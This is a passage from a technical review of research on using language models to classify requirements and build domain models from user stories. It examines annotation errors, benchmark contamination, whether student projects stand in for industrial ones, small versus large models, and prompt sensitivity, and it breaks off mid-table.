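In the earlier example of a project with 1,000 requirements, 100 of which concern security, suppose the annotators miss ten of the 100 and label ten unrelated requirements as security by mistake. Only 2% of the labels are wrong. A perfect model flags the 100 requirements that really concern security, but measured against the reference labels, ten of its flags are false alarms and it misses ten requirements. Its precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 0.90 instead of 1.00. A less accurate model that made the same mistakes as the annotators would score higher.

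Suppose the students correctly labelled the 532 requirements that have a single aspect in the 2019 version of PROMISE, and a perfect model classifies all of them correctly. The other 93 have both aspects or neither, so the original task has no correct answer for them. If the model chooses between the two labels at random for these, it will disagree with the students on about 46, and its overall accuracy will be about 93%. Tang and colleagues report weighted F1 scores of 0.95 on this task for two models, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama 3.1. The models may have guessed how students usually label a sentence that contains a time limit, or learned this from the prompt, which included similar PROMISE requirements with their labels. Either way, an improvement from 0.93 to 0.95 on this set could mean only that a model has become better at predicting the students' labelling habits.

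Removing the disputed items makes the labels more reliable but also makes the test easier. Kamal, Kabir and Islam (2026), in *GitReq*, did this with a new set of feature requests and similar issues from GitHub, a site where developers host code. Seven annotators worked in two teams, and each text received three or four independent labels. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.72. For 2,437 of the roughly 8,500 texts, no label had a majority. Discussion settled 285 of these, and the researchers removed the other 2,152. Their reasons were:

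| Reason for removal | Texts |
|---|---|
| Too unclear to classify | 803 |
| Several quality concerns at once | 706 |
| Mostly program code | 421 |
| Annotators still disagreed | 222 |

The final GitReq set has 6,302 issues. A tool in daily use would also have to handle the quarter of issues that the researchers removed, so it would probably perform worse than it does on GitReq.

The way Kamal and colleagues collected the issues also affects what the labels mean. They accepted an issue as functional only if it contained formal wording such as "must" or "shall" and no words such as "performance" or "security". Issues in the quality classes did not need formal wording. One of these, a request to support a new version of Ubuntu, is labelled portability, though a developer could just as well call it a feature. GPT-5.2 had a precision of 0.40 for the functional class, which means it labelled as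 functional about 620 issues that the annotators had given a quality label. Some of these are surely mistakes, but others may be reasonable because the issue could fit either class.

Dataset creators can also keep disagreements in the data. Limaylla-Lunarejo, Condori-Fernandez and Luaces (2022), in *ReSpaN*, collected Spanish requirements from students' final projects, obtained at least three labels for each, and marked those without a majority as "No agreement". Researchers can therefore report results for clear and disputed requirements separately. For a test of ambiguous pronouns, Abualhaija and colleagues took 200 requirements from PURE and counted a pronoun as ambiguous if either of two readers thought so or if the two understood it differently, which gave 103 ambiguous requirements. The tool should detect pronouns that two careful readers understand differently, because developers may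 also understand them differently.

### Have the models already seen the answers?

PROMISE has been online since 2007 in several copies and formats, and many papers quote from it, so any recent language model may have been trained on it. This contamination can raise a model's score without making it better at classifying new requirements. Training on the text of a requirement, such as the one about adding films, gives a model little advantage unless the training data also included the label, which the model may be able to recall.

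*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) argues that researchers need to measure contamination for each benchmark separately. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) lists many methods for detecting it, and at least four kinds of test would suit requirements data.

One test for contamination is to give a model the beginning of a dataset item and ask it to continue. Most requirements are too predictable for this, since a model could finish "The system shall be easy to" without having seen it. But one PROMISE item requires part of a system called WCS to export spreadsheets in Microsoft Excel and Lotus 1-2-3 formats. A model that supplies Lotus 1-2-3 from the opening words has almost certainly seen the sentence. Failing the test is much weaker evidence that a model hasn't seen an item, because a model can be influenced by text it can't recite. *Does Data Contamination Detection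 Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) examines the assumptions behind such tests.

Researchers can also paraphrase the requirements. If a model relies on remembered sentences, its score should fall when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Since a paraphrase may also be clearer or vaguer than the original, a fair test compares the change in score with the change from paraphrasing requirements that the model can't have seen.

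A model cannot have memorised test data created after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. The GitReq labels meet this condition because GPT-5.2 already existed when Kamal and colleagues made them. They write that their procedure introduces no data leakage, but the issues themselves were public before they were labelled. About 79% of the issues in the quality classes also carried a matching label from the developers on GitHub, so a model could have seen something close to the answer. Study II is less exposed to this risk because its raters judged the links after the models had proposed them, so there were no reference labels to memorise.

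Relabelling is probably the most informative test of whether a model has memorised PROMISE, because two sets of labels already exist. A researcher could count how often a model gives the old label for requirements whose labels changed. A model that has memorised the original file should give the old label more often than its answers to similar new requirements would predict.

No published study appears to have run any of these tests for contamination on PROMISE, SecReq or PURE. Authors rarely discuss the risk either. In *Which AI Technique Is Better to Classify Requirements?*, El-Hajjami, Fafin and Salinesi (2023) state that the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 extended to September 2021. PROMISE and its 2019 relabelling had both been released by then, but El-Hajjami and colleagues don't list contamination as a threat to validity. They do acknowledge that the annotators' judgements were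 subjective. Mallya and colleagues don't list contamination either, although both of their datasets were public years before the models they tested were released.

In a study with a different aim, Alhoshan and colleagues changed the text of requirements and the format of labels in PROMISE and SecReq. Three families of models (Bloom, Gemma and Llama) performed about as well as before, which is indirect evidence that they did not depend on remembering exact sentences.

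El-Hajjami and colleagues tested GPT-4 on PROMISE and on four lesser-known sets with labels from the same 2019 study. They also trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on three-quarters of PROMISE. The table shows F-beta scores for finding requirements that have only a quality aspect. It leaves out the fourth set, Dronology, which contains only two such requirements.

| Test set | LSTM trained on PROMISE | GPT-4, zero-shot (2023) |
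|---|---|---|
| Remaining quarter of PROMISE | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| ReqView | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Leeds Library | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| WASP | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The LSTM's scores show the advantage of familiarity with PROMISE. GPT-4's scores show no such advantage, so it probably wasn't reproducing memorized labels. The comparison is rough, because β differs between the sets, the sets are small and all of them were public. It also provides no evidence about later models, because the relabelled versions and the papers about them have had more time to enter those models' training data.

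### Can student projects stand in for industrial ones?

Companies rarely publish their requirements, which can reveal product plans or security details. Bozyigit and colleagues mention a study of four industrial documents whose texts remained private, and call this typical. El-Hajjami and colleagues wanted to use all eight sets from the 2019 relabelling study but could obtain only five, because the other three are confidential. Of those three, one comes from the European Space Agency's Euclid mission and two come from IT projects.

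The 2019 study is the most direct comparison of student and industrial requirements. Dalpiaz and colleagues rebuilt a well-known classifier that relied on 500 features, such as particular words and word sequences. They trained it on PROMISE to find requirements with a quality aspect, then tested it on seven other datasets. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random requirement with a quality aspect above a random one without, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

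| Test data | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random quarter of PROMISE | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Whole PROMISE projects kept out of training | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Seven other sets, average | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Part of the drop occurs within PROMISE. When requirements from one project are in both the training and the test data, the classifier can learn the project's vocabulary and the habits of its requirements writers. Putting each project entirely in either the training or the test data removes that advantage. The rest of the drop comes from testing on requirements from outside PROMISE. On the Euclid requirements, the AUC was 0.54.

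The classifier's average AUC was practically the same on the three confidential sets (0.56) as on the four public ones (0.59), so these scores don't show that industrial requirements are harder than public ones. The public sets include requirements for a university library and for research on drones, which aren't typical industrial data. The classifier seems to have learned one group of students' writing style, and it performed poorly on requirements written by almost anyone else.

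A language model that receives only an instruction has not been fitted to PROMISE in this way, and GPT-4's similar scores across the sets suggest that a change of project affects it less. But those sets were all public, so the scores don't show how well it would do on a confidential document. The experiment by Lubos and colleagues gives reason for caution, since Llama 2 agreed with people far less on the real smart-home project than on the stopwatch app. The categories can also differ greatly, from twelve in PROMISE to hundreds in the industrial lists that Abdeen and colleagues used.

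Companies may also want to classify requirements for purposes that the public datasets don't cover. Bashir, Abbas and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Classification for Smart Allocation*, worked with the train manufacturer Alstom on assigning requirements to teams. The correct team depends on how the company is organised, so a model can't learn this from a public dataset. The researchers note that there is little evidence on how well existing classifiers work in industry.

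Open-source projects are real software with real users, so in some ways they are better stand-ins than student projects. But their developers mostly discuss requirements in short, informal issues, and Kamal and colleagues observe that these rarely contain the formal "shall" sentences of a specification. GitReq and the Rust data in Study II are therefore good for testing a tool that will read issues and chats, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would handle a contract for a railway signalling system. Mallya and colleagues likewise say that their results on app reviews may not carry over to industrial data or issue trackers.

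A company considering a model can avoid much of this uncertainty by labelling a random sample of its own requirements. If the model is 80% accurate on a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval is about six percentage points either way, which is precise enough to rule out a poor tool. Two people can label the sample independently to measure how often they agree.

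## Do larger models do better on requirements tasks?

A company testing models on its own requirements still has to choose which models to try. Paying for a frontier model and sending it confidential requirements is worthwhile only if it gives better answers than a small model.

*Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) points out that no parameter count universally separates small models from large ones. Some published definitions set the limit for small models somewhere between 5 and 10 billion parameters, and others count a model as small if it runs at a usable speed on consumer hardware.

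### Five small models against three large ones

*Does Model Size Matter?* (Zadenoori, De Martino and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of small and large models on requirements tasks. It tested five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters against GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude-4, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The models had to separate functional from non-functional requirements in PROMISE, judge functional and quality aspects separately in the 2019 relabelled version of PROMISE, and find security requirements in SecReq. All eight received the same prompt, which defined the categories, gave four examples per class and asked for reasoning before the answer. The study ran each model three times per task and used the majority label.

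These are the F1 scores from October 2025. The last column is the plain mean of the other three.

| Model | PROMISE | Relabelled PROMISE | SecReq | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Grok-4 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
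| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Claude-4 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The large models average 0.820 and the small ones 0.804, a difference that Zadenoori and colleagues found was not statistically significant (p = 0.296). If the type of model made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 30% of the time. The dataset affected the scores much more than the type of model did, with effect sizes of 0.63 and 0.04 respectively. They conclude that small models are a valid alternative for classifying requirements.

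The paper's text and its results table don't fully agree. The introduction reports an F1 of 0.76 for Llama-3-8B on PROMISE and describes it as the best small model, but its score in the table is 0.80, the joint lowest on that dataset. The overall averages in the text are 0.793 and 0.818, a gap of 0.025 instead of 0.016. No corrected version seems to have appeared, and Dąbrowski and colleagues still cited the 2025 preprint in August 2026. The figures here come from the table because it lists every model.

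The significance tests don't match the scores in the table either. For PROMISE, the paper reports a rank statistic of U = 7 with p = 0.134. With five models against three, U ranges from 0 to 15, so a value of 7 is near the midpoint and would give p = 1. Exact rank tests on the table's scores give p-values of 0.48 for PROMISE, 0.73 for the relabelled version and 0.39 for SecReq. The paper's conclusion that no difference is significant still holds, but the published test results probably come from an earlier set of scores.

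### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "equal"

With only eight models, a test can fail to find a difference even if one exists. There are 56 ways to choose which three of the eight places in a ranking go to the large models, so even if all three large models beat all five small ones, the exact two-sided p-value would be 2/56, or 0.036. The usual Bonferroni correction for testing three datasets lowers the threshold to 0.017, so no result within a single dataset could have been significant.

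The main test combines all three datasets, but it treats the 24 scores as independent even though each model contributes three of them. A simple alternative compares the eight models' mean scores, shown in the last column of the table. If small and large models vary about equally around their group averages, the 95% confidence interval for the large models' lead runs from roughly −0.01 to 0.04. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, a slight advantage for small models, or an advantage of about 0.04 for large ones.

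If large models truly led by 0.016 and varied as much as these eight do, a t-test on five small and three large models would detect the lead only about 28% of the time. Raising this detection rate, called statistical power, to the customary 80% would take about a dozen models of each kind. Zadenoori and colleagues acknowledge that the large models were ahead on average on every dataset and that the small sample probably kept the test from detecting a real difference. They add that a loss of two points would be acceptable because small models have advantages in privacy and resources.

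That last argument should be supported with an equivalence test. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then test two hypotheses, that the large models lead by at least the margin and that the small models do. If they can reject both, the models are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin in both directions. Here that interval runs from about −0.003 to 0.035, so the two groups would pass with a margin of 0.05 but fail with one of 0.02. The data therefore don't support the claim that small models lose at most two points.

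The margin has to depend on how the results will be used, and researchers should set it before they see the scores. A two-point difference can mean 20 more wrong labels among 1,000 requirements. That matters little if an analyst reads every label, but it matters more if the 20 are security requirements that nobody checks again.

### Comparing two particular models

Testing more models would help show whether larger models are better in general. A company usually has a narrower question, such as whether Claude-4 is better than Llama-3-8B for its own requirements, and to answer that it needs to test the models on more requirements.

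If a model labels 83% of the 625 requirements in PROMISE correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about plus or minus three points. The interval for the difference between two models tested on separate samples of that size is about plus or minus four points, so a two-point gap is well within sampling error.

Both models label the same requirements, however, and a paired test makes use of that. It ignores the items that both models get right or both get wrong, and looks only at those where exactly one is right. McNemar's test asks whether these are split more unevenly than coin tosses would be. A lead of 13 correct answers out of 625 is about two points, but its p-value depends on how often the models differ:

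| Items where exactly one model is right | Only the large model right | Only the small model right | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 (5%) | 22 | 9 | 0.03 |
| 63 (10%) | 38 | 25 | 0.13 |
| 125 (20%) | 69 | 56 | 0.28 |

The example uses accuracy because it is easy to count. For F1, researchers can swap the two models' answers at random on each item, recalculate both scores, and repeat this many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the observed one. Either test requires each model's answer to each requirement, which a table of averages doesn't contain. Publishing those answers requires no further runs.

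### What the dataset effect means

The effect size of 0.63 for the dataset means that some classification tasks are harder than others, but the choice of model can still matter. A team can choose its model but not its requirements, so the relevant comparison is between models on the same dataset.

The average F1 is eight points lower on the relabelled PROMISE than on the original. Both contain the same requirements, so the difference can only come from the labels, the questions and the scoring.

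Qwen2-7B had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.55 on the relabelled version, and Falcon3-7B was similar. Of the 625 requirements, 310 have a functional aspect and 382 have a quality aspect, so a program that answered "yes" to both questions every time would have an average recall of 1.00, precision of 0.55 and F1 of 0.71. If the published scores are averages for the "yes" answers, as the figures suggest, Qwen2-7B said yes to nearly everything, which would explain the high recall that Zadenoori and colleagues describe as a remarkable advantage of small models. Its F1 of 0.70 and Grok-4's 0.69 would then be slightly worse than the score from always answering "yes". Claude-4's 0.80 and Llama-3-8B's 0.78 are clearly better, so the choice of model matters a good deal on this dataset, though the best small model is almost level with the best large one.

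### What else changes with size

The comparison is described as a test of size, but Zadenoori and colleagues acknowledge that the exact sizes of the three large models are undisclosed. They estimate that these models have 1 to 2 trillion parameters, and the claim that the small models are up to 300 times smaller depends on that estimate.

The study uses the term "large model" only for commercial models that run on the provider's servers, and leaves out open models with more than 100 billion parameters. It therefore compares open models on a local machine with paid services. A provider can add instructions that the user doesn't see, have the model reason at length before it answers, or update the model without notice. Any of these could change a model's score without changing its size.

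The two groups also differ in age and training. The small models mostly came out between spring 2024 and early 2025, and the large ones between May and August 2025. Newer models usually benefit from better training data and more instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to follow requests rather than just continue a text. The identity of one small model is uncertain because the method description lists Falcon-7B, while the results list Falcon3-7B, a later generation.

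Study I shows how such differences can outweigh size. Phi-3 Mini has 3.8 billion parameters and Llama 2 has 7 billion, but Phi-3 Mini had the higher F1 in five of their six comparisons on app reviews. With a few examples in the prompt, for instance, it scored 0.68 on request types and Llama 2 scored 0.57. Phi-3 Mini is newer, and it may also have been the only one of the five models with instruction tuning, because the links that Dąbrowski and colleagues give for the other four lead to versions without it. If they used those versions, the comparison is even weaker evidence about the effect of size.

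Contamination could also favour the larger models, since they can memorise more text. Studies generally don't test these datasets for contamination, but *BT-APE* (Zadenoori, Alhoshan and colleagues, 2026) does. It had the same five small models continue requirements from PROMISE and SecReq, and measured how many words the continuations shared with the originals. The average similarity was 0.10 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the small models don't seem to recite the text. There is no comparable result for the three large models.

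The same paper found that small models did clearly better with automatically optimised prompts than with the type of prompt used in the size comparison. The small models can therefore score higher than the table shows, and the large models may be able to as well. Giving every model the same prompt is fair in one sense, but that prompt may suit some models better than others.

### When a correlation with size misleads

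Model size can be a confusing guide to performance. When Abdeen and colleagues tested 14 models on an industrial labelling task, F1 tended to fall as the number of parameters rose, with a rank correlation of −0.65. Taken alone, this suggests that companies should choose the smallest model they can find.

The models in this experiment did not answer a prompt. Each one turned the requirement and the description of every possible class into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the program picked the 15 classes whose embeddings were most similar to the requirement's. The table shows the share of correct labels among those 15 picks, averaged over the six lists of classes:

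| Model | Parameters | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 66 million | 0.59 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 0.55 |
| T5-large | 770 million | 0.58 |
| T5-xl | 3 billion | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 0.03 |
| 15 random classes | none | 0.04 |

Within the T5 family, recall rises with size. The negative correlation arises because the largest models all belong to families that did badly. The versions of MiniLM and T5 used here had extra training for comparing the meaning of sentences. Llama 2 was trained to predict the next word, and its embeddings were hardly better than random selection for this purpose. The 70-billion-parameter version also ran in compressed form, which may have hurt it further. Abdeen and colleagues likewise attribute the result more to model type than to size, and warn against concluding that large parameter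 counts are useless.

A fair test of size would compare several sizes of one model family, with the same training method and prompt. The T5 rows come close, and show a gain of eight points for about 14 times as many parameters. No comparable series exists for current models prompted to do requirements tasks.

### Domain models from user stories

The gap was much larger when the models had to produce a structure instead of a label. *A Comparative Study of Large and Small Language Models* (Chou, Aydemir and Dalpiaz, 2026) tested three models on deriving domain models from user stories. A domain model lists the things a system deals with (classes) and the relations between them (associations). For a ticket shop, "customer" and "ticket" might be classes, and "customer buys ticket" an association.

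The test material was 487 user stories from nine projects. GPT-o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, competed with Llama3-8B and with Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also included Visual Narrator, a program about ten years old that extracts classes with fixed grammatical rules. F0.5 favours precision, which they call validity, and F2 favours recall, which they call completeness. These are averages over the nine projects:

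| | GPT-o1 | Qwen-14B | Llama3-8B | Visual Narrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes, F0.5 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Classes, F2 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Associations, F0.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.58 | not tested |
| Associations, F2 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.57 | not tested |

GPT-o1 led the small models by 9 to 25 points, compared with a gap of about two points in the classification study. The small models tended to stop following earlier instructions, so the researchers split their prompts into four steps, while GPT-o1 needed only two. Even with this extra help, the small models did worse, more often proposing classes that were irrelevant or were just properties of another class.

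Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. Classifying a requirement means reading one sentence and choosing between two answers, whereas building a domain model requires an LLM to consider about 50 user stories together and decide, for example, that "grade" and "school grade" are the same thing. Imperfect labels may also hide differences between models' classification performance. But GPT-o1 differs from Llama3-8B in its extensive training in step-by-step reasoning as well as in size.

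The study found no significant difference between GPT-o1 and Qwen-14B on the completeness of associations (0.82 versus 0.67, p = 0.0855), even though GPT-o1 scored higher on all nine projects. The test uses only the order in which the three models ranked on each project, which was always GPT-o1, Qwen-14B, Llama3-8B. When the order is the same on all nine projects, adjacent models always get a p-value of about 0.086, regardless of the size of the gap between their scores. A sign test on GPT-o1 and Qwen-14B alone gives p = 0.004.

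Chou and colleagues attribute the lack of statistical significance to the small sample. *Visual Narrator 2.0*, a Utrecht thesis on the same comparison, calls Qwen-14B's completeness comparable to GPT-o1's and concludes that small models can rival large ones on this measure. Chou and colleagues' reading is better, because GPT-o1 led in every project, by 15 points on average.

Surprisingly, the old rule-based program found classes about as well as the small models or better. GPT-o1 scored 6 to 9 points higher than the program. This difference was not statistically significant, but the same caution about small samples applies.

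### Long documents

In Study II, Dąbrowski and colleagues first piloted the traceability tasks on two of the Rust project goals, using Mistral and Llama, which had been among the best small models in Study I. These models could not process enough of the developer chats at once and ran slowly on local hardware, so the main study used only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

The pilot was a reasonable basis for that decision, but it is weak evidence about the effect of model size. The paper gives no scores for the small models, and their main obstacle was a context window of 8,000 tokens. Small models can have much longer windows. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has a window of 128,000 tokens, the same as the paper lists for the two frontier models. A small model with a long window may still reason less well over long text, but testing that would require giving small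 and frontier models the same text.

### Smaller models with training

A team with labelled requirements can also fine-tune an encoder such as BERT. An encoder turns text into numbers that a classifier can use, but doesn't write text. The standard version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, which makes it far smaller than even the small models.

*Are Prompts All You Need?* (Binkhonain and Alfayaz, 2025) summarises a study in which a fine-tuned BERT separated functional from non-functional requirements in PROMISE with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.95. None of the eight models in the size comparison scored above 0.88 on either measure for that dataset. BERT had the advantage of training on other PROMISE requirements, so its lead might not carry over to other data.

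Binkhonain and Alfayaz's own experiment was more favourable to prompting. They tested five prompted models on PROMISE and SecReq, and the best ones matched or exceeded a fine-tuned encoder, especially with examples in the prompt. However, they chose the best combination of model and prompt for each task before comparing it with the encoder. The best score from many attempts is usually partly due to luck, so a fair comparison would require choosing the combination on one set of requirements and testing it on another.

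Alhoshan and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their comparison, small embedding-only models, such as All-Mini, generally classified requirements better than text-generating models. The text-generating models were older and fairly small, so this doesn't show how current frontier models would compare. Still, a study that compares only prompted models can miss the best option for a simple classification task.

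The choice then depends on how many labelled examples a team has. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (2024) estimated that a specialised small model needs about 100 on average to match a general large one. The estimate comes from ordinary text classification and older models, so the number may be higher for newer general models. The study also found that larger models were not consistently better. Given a few examples in the prompt, the smallest general models did better than larger ones at sorting news articles and judging the tone of film reviews, but worse at answering questions about a passage. The difference between these tasks resembles the difference between sorting single requirements and building a domain model.

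### Cost, privacy and energy

Researchers often give cost, privacy and energy as reasons to prefer small models, but seldom measure them. Zadenoori and colleagues report running times, but not prices or energy use. The fastest large model took 138 seconds on SecReq, 162 on PROMISE and 300 on its relabelled version, while the small models averaged about 400 seconds on a machine with one high-end graphics card. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets the fastest large model against the average small one. A delay of a few minutes also hardly matters for a few hundred requirements.

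Hardware makes a larger difference. In Study I, the small models ran on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory, and three runs over 1,278 reviews took two to five hours per model. This is acceptable for an overnight job but too slow for interactive use. In the experiment by Abdeen and colleagues, labelling a whole set of requirements took less than a minute on a card with 11 GB.

Privacy depends on where a model runs. A company that can't send its requirements to a provider can run a small model on its own machines, and this may decide its choice regardless of F1 scores. It could also run a large open model in-house if it can afford the hardware, so the choice of model size depends partly on how much the company will spend to keep its data private.

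The clearest energy measurements come from a related task, sorting the notes that developers attach to code changes. *Exploring the Performance of ML Model Size for Classification* (2025) found that Naïve Bayes, a simple statistical method, and an LSTM network performed about as well as large language models and used a fraction of the energy. Replacing a frontier model with an 8-billion-parameter one may therefore save much less energy than not using a large language model at all, at least for simple sorting.

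Maintenance can favour the larger model. Dąbrowski and colleagues argue that few organisations will adapt and maintain a small model just for traceability when one general frontier model can support many kinds of work. This is persuasive for a team that traces requirements a few times a year. But for a company that sorts thousands of confidential requirements every month, a small fine-tuned classifier could easily be worth the effort of labelling a few hundred examples.

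## How much does the prompt change the result?

The comparison of small and large models used a single prompt, and another prompt might have produced a different ranking. Several studies have tested this by running the same models on the same requirements with different prompts.

### Five small models and three prompts

In Study I, Mallya and colleagues had five small models classify app reviews by type of NFR and by type of request. Each model did both tasks with a zero-shot, a few-shot and a chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt. These are the F1 scores from October 2025, for models that were already old by then:

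| Model | NFR type: zero-shot | NFR type: few-shot | NFR type: CoT | Request type: zero-shot | Request type: few-shot | Request type: CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Mistral | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
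| Average | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

On request type, Gemma 2 beats Phi-3 Mini by nine points with the zero-shot prompt but trails it by six with chain-of-thought. Switching to chain-of-thought moves Gemma 2 from second place to fourth and Phi-3 Mini from fourth to second. On NFR type, the same switch drops Phi-3 Mini from third place to last.

Some of these changes may be due to chance. The request-type test has 512 reviews, so a single score has a sampling error of about four points either way. Gemma 2's five-point loss could therefore be chance, but Phi-3 Mini's ten-point gain is less likely to be. Most of the differences on NFR type are only two or three points.

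Llama 2 changed the most, rising from 0.32 to 0.57 when the prompt included examples. Without examples, its recall was 0.36, barely above the 0.33 or so that random guessing among three classes would give. Llama 2 also accounts for more than half of the increase in the average. Without it, the average rises from 0.65 to 0.70 instead of from 0.59 to 0.68.

The examples came from the same dataset as the test reviews, and Mallya and colleagues don't say whether they removed them from the test. Leaving three examples in would have little direct effect, since they would make up only 0.6% of the 512 reviews. The examples give the model a more important advantage by showing how these particular annotators labelled reviews. Mallya and colleagues also refined their prompts in a pilot study. If the pilot used some of the test reviews, the prompts may fit those reviews better than new ones.

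Dąbrowski and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting suits tasks that need more reasoning, such as recognising NFR types, and that few-shot prompting suits recognising request types. Most of the models fit this pattern. Phi-3 Mini, however, did better with few-shot prompting on NFR types and with chain-of-thought prompting on request types, where the difference was only one point.

### Sixteen prompts for the same requirements

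Binkhonain and Alfayaz (2025) tested more prompts on newer models. They gave each model 16 prompts, which combined zero, one, three or five examples with a professional role (a "persona"), a request for step-by-step reasoning, both or neither. The table shows macro F1 for separating functional from non-functional requirements in PROMISE. The last two columns cover all 16 prompts.

| Model | No examples | Five examples | Five examples and reasoning | Mean | Lowest to highest |
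|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.37–0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.57–0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.65–0.92 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.52–0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25–0.79 |

Without examples, Claude 3 Haiku is the best of the five models and GPT-4 Turbo the worst. With five examples, GPT-4 Turbo ties for second place and Claude 3 Haiku is fourth. For every model, the gap between its best and worst prompts is larger than the gap between the best and worst models without examples.

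These scores come from a tenth of each dataset, about 63 requirements for this task, so a score of 0.88 has a margin of error of about eight points. GPT-4 Turbo's gain of 35 points is far too large to be sampling error, but many of the smaller differences could be. The test for types of NFR is even less reliable because it has about 37 requirements in ten classes. The rarest classes probably have one requirement each, so a single answer can move the macro F1 by ten points. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.85 on this test with three examples and 0.94 when the prompt also gave it a role, a difference that could come from a single requirement.

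The examples may also have caused problems. Binkhonain and Alfayaz chose them at random and did not make sure that every class appeared, because covering ten classes would have required at least ten examples. A prompt with one example can show only one of the possible answers. On the functional/non-functional task, adding a single example lowered the score of Claude 3 Haiku from 0.73 to 0.66 and that of Llama 3.2 from 0.67 to 0.40.

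### Small changes of wording

Alhoshan and colleagues changed the wording of the prompt without adding any examples. They tested Bloom (560 million parameters), Gemma (2 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion). The prompts stated that a requirement "is about" or "belongs to" usability, asked the same thing as a question, or put a definition of usability before the statement. They ran 450 experiments, covering every combination of the three models, six prompts, five tasks and five variants of each dataset.

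On the two-class tasks, replacing "is about" with "belongs to" in the plain statement raised average weighted precision from 0.46 to 0.56. The prompt had a statistically significant effect on precision, recall and F1, but the small changes to the datasets did not.

But these models' weighted recall, which is the same as accuracy, averaged only about 0.50, roughly what tossing a coin would achieve. The wording may therefore have changed which way the models guessed more than how well they understood the requirements. Alhoshan and colleagues recommend plain statements as the most effective prompts, but the combinations of model and prompt they selected as best for the three two-class tasks used a definition once and a question twice.

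### When more examples lower the score

In *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025), Tang and colleagues tested whether adding more examples to the prompt keeps improving results. They gave seven models up to 160 examples from PROMISE or PURE, chosen at random, by similarity of meaning, or by TF-IDF, a measure that gives more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the collection. With TF-IDF, a requirement about encryption would get examples that also mention encryption. This method worked best for six of the seven models.

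On PURE, most models did best with about 5 to 20 examples. With more examples, the scores of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B gradually fell, DeepSeek-V3's levelled off, and Mistral 7B's kept rising. Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start. Binkhonain and Alfayaz also found that examples hurt this model when it separated functional from non-functional requirements, but helped it sort non-functional requirements into types.

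The decline was steeper when the models had to choose among all twelve PROMISE classes. Beyond 80 examples, Llama 3.2 3B increasingly gave several labels to requirements that should have had one. The two GPT models' performance didn't drop much on this task, and DeepSeek-V3 improved noticeably between 120 and 160 examples.

Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to models' limited ability to use long prompts. This is plausible, particularly for the small models, but the added examples are also less relevant when a program picks the most similar requirements first. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare long and short prompts whose examples are equally relevant.

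Another problem is that the researchers used one part of PROMISE to choose the best number of examples for each model, then measured the final scores by cross-validation on the whole dataset, including the requirements that had guided the choice. This probably matters little for the general shape of the curves, but it matters more for the claim that Llama 3.1 8B beat the best fine-tuned model, because the lead was only one point.

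### How many requirements go into one prompt?

Researchers also make choices that they rarely describe as part of the prompt. Most put one requirement in each prompt, but a team with thousands to classify could save time and money by sending them in batches. In 2025, van Can, Aydemir and Dalpiaz, in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, tested batches of 1 to 64 requirements with three models that can run locally. The table shows their F1 scores for finding quality aspects in a sample of 192 PROMISE requirements:

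| Requirements per prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B |
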